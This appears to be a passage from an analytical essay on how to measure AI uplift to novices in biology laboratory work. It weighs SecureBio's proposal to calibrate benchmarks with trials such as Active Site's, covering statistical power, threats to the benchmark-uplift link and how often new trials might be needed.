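The result seems plausible but is not well supported, because the correction comes from 16 people using older tools and nobody knows whether today's workers overestimate by the same amount. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, overestimation varies between groups, and publishing a correction can change how much people overestimate.

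SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" proposal for biology would use benchmarks in place of surveys. A few trials would calibrate the benchmarks, which developers would then rerun on each new model. SecureBio expects this to cut the cost by about a factor of ten or more, and to work before a model is released. Existing data support some of the proposal's premises better than others.

A trial can calibrate a benchmark only if it measures uplift precisely enough. Active Site's interval for a typical task would link the benchmark scores of mid-2025 models to an uplift ratio anywhere between 0.74 and 2.62. Even if a benchmark tracked uplift perfectly, its predictions for later models would still have this uncertainty. Easier tasks or scores for partial progress would narrow the interval without requiring more participants, but the trial would then measure something further from the target.

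SecureBio's approach also requires that differences between models in the laboratory match their differences on the benchmark. Checking this requires a trial in which each group uses only one model, and the models should differ widely in ability. Active Site's participants instead divided their use among OpenAI's models (42%), Gemini (33%) and Claude (26%). A trial would need about 150 people per model to have 80% power to detect a difference between 60% of novices completing a task with one model and 75% with another. Comparing three models and a group without AI would take about 600 people, roughly four times as many as Active Site had.

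Another premise is that researchers can trace participants' failures to specific weaknesses in the model, and that benchmark questions reveal the same weaknesses. Active Site already has much of the data needed to trace the failures, including chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks. A benchmark could capture failures such as the models' recommendations of wrong materials, but not a clumsy hand movement or a question that the novice never thought to ask.

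Even a clear mistake by the model in the logs doesn't prove that a better answer would have led to success, because the participant might have failed at the next step. A commenter on SecureBio's essay makes this objection and suggests a more modest use of the logs, as case studies of mistakes that newer models would no longer make. Researchers could go further and test whether better answers would have helped, by giving some participants in a new trial a corrected version of the advice and seeing how many more succeed. This experiment would be much smaller than a full trial, since it could start at the step where people had gone wrong.

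The last premise is that the link will hold for models that don't exist yet, and several changes could break it:

- Developers train models on questions like those in the benchmark, so scores rise faster than usefulness.
- The benchmark saturates, so scores stop rising while uplift continues to grow.
- People get better at using AI, which raises uplift even if the model stays the same.
- A new interface makes the same model more useful. For example, a system that watches through a camera could correct a novice's technique, and a text benchmark wouldn't register the change.
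- Developers add or remove safeguards. Active Site tested models without safety filters, so its results can't show how much help a protected model gives.

Calibrating with more trials on old models would not protect against any of these. A benchmark in which novices use the AI, like the tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, would at least detect improvements in users' skill and in some interfaces. It would cost more than an automated benchmark but much less than a laboratory trial. Another commenter on SecureBio's essay suggests a similar test in which people with and without AI write laboratory protocols and a trusted practitioner tries them out. Novices with AI sometimes scored half as much as the models alone, so such a test could correlate better with uplift than the models' own scores do.

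### How often to run a new trial

SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one large trial a year. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the link between benchmark scores and uplift changes, how precise the last trial was, and how close the estimated uplift is to the level that would change a decision.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards once it can no longer rule out a threefold gain. The upper end of Active Site's interval for a typical task is 2.62, just below that limit. Suppose also that the link drifts by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithm of the uplift ratio, or about 20%. The variance from this drift adds to the trial's variance, so the interval widens over time. The table shows when its upper end reaches 3.

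| What the benchmark predicts for new models | Trial the size of Active Site's | Trial four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| No change in uplift | 15 months | 38 months |
| 10% more uplift | 4 months | 27 months |
| 20% more uplift | Already above 3 | 19 months |

With the smaller trial, a modest rise in benchmark scores would require a new trial almost immediately. The larger trial stays useful for over a year and a half in every row, so one large trial every two years could be better than a small one every year. But the larger trial would cost more, the drift rate here is invented, and a sudden change such as a new interface could make even a large trial out of date within weeks.

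Measuring the real drift rate requires at least two trials with the same tasks and a model in common. Anthropic's virus reconstruction trial took a step in this direction by including two older models alongside Claude Opus 4.5. If a laboratory trial in 2027 gave one group the same models as Active Site's trial, any change in that group's results relative to a group without AI would come from the participants, the setting or chance. The researchers could then separate that change from the effect of newer models. Developers would have to keep the old models available, and a funder would have to pay for the additional group.
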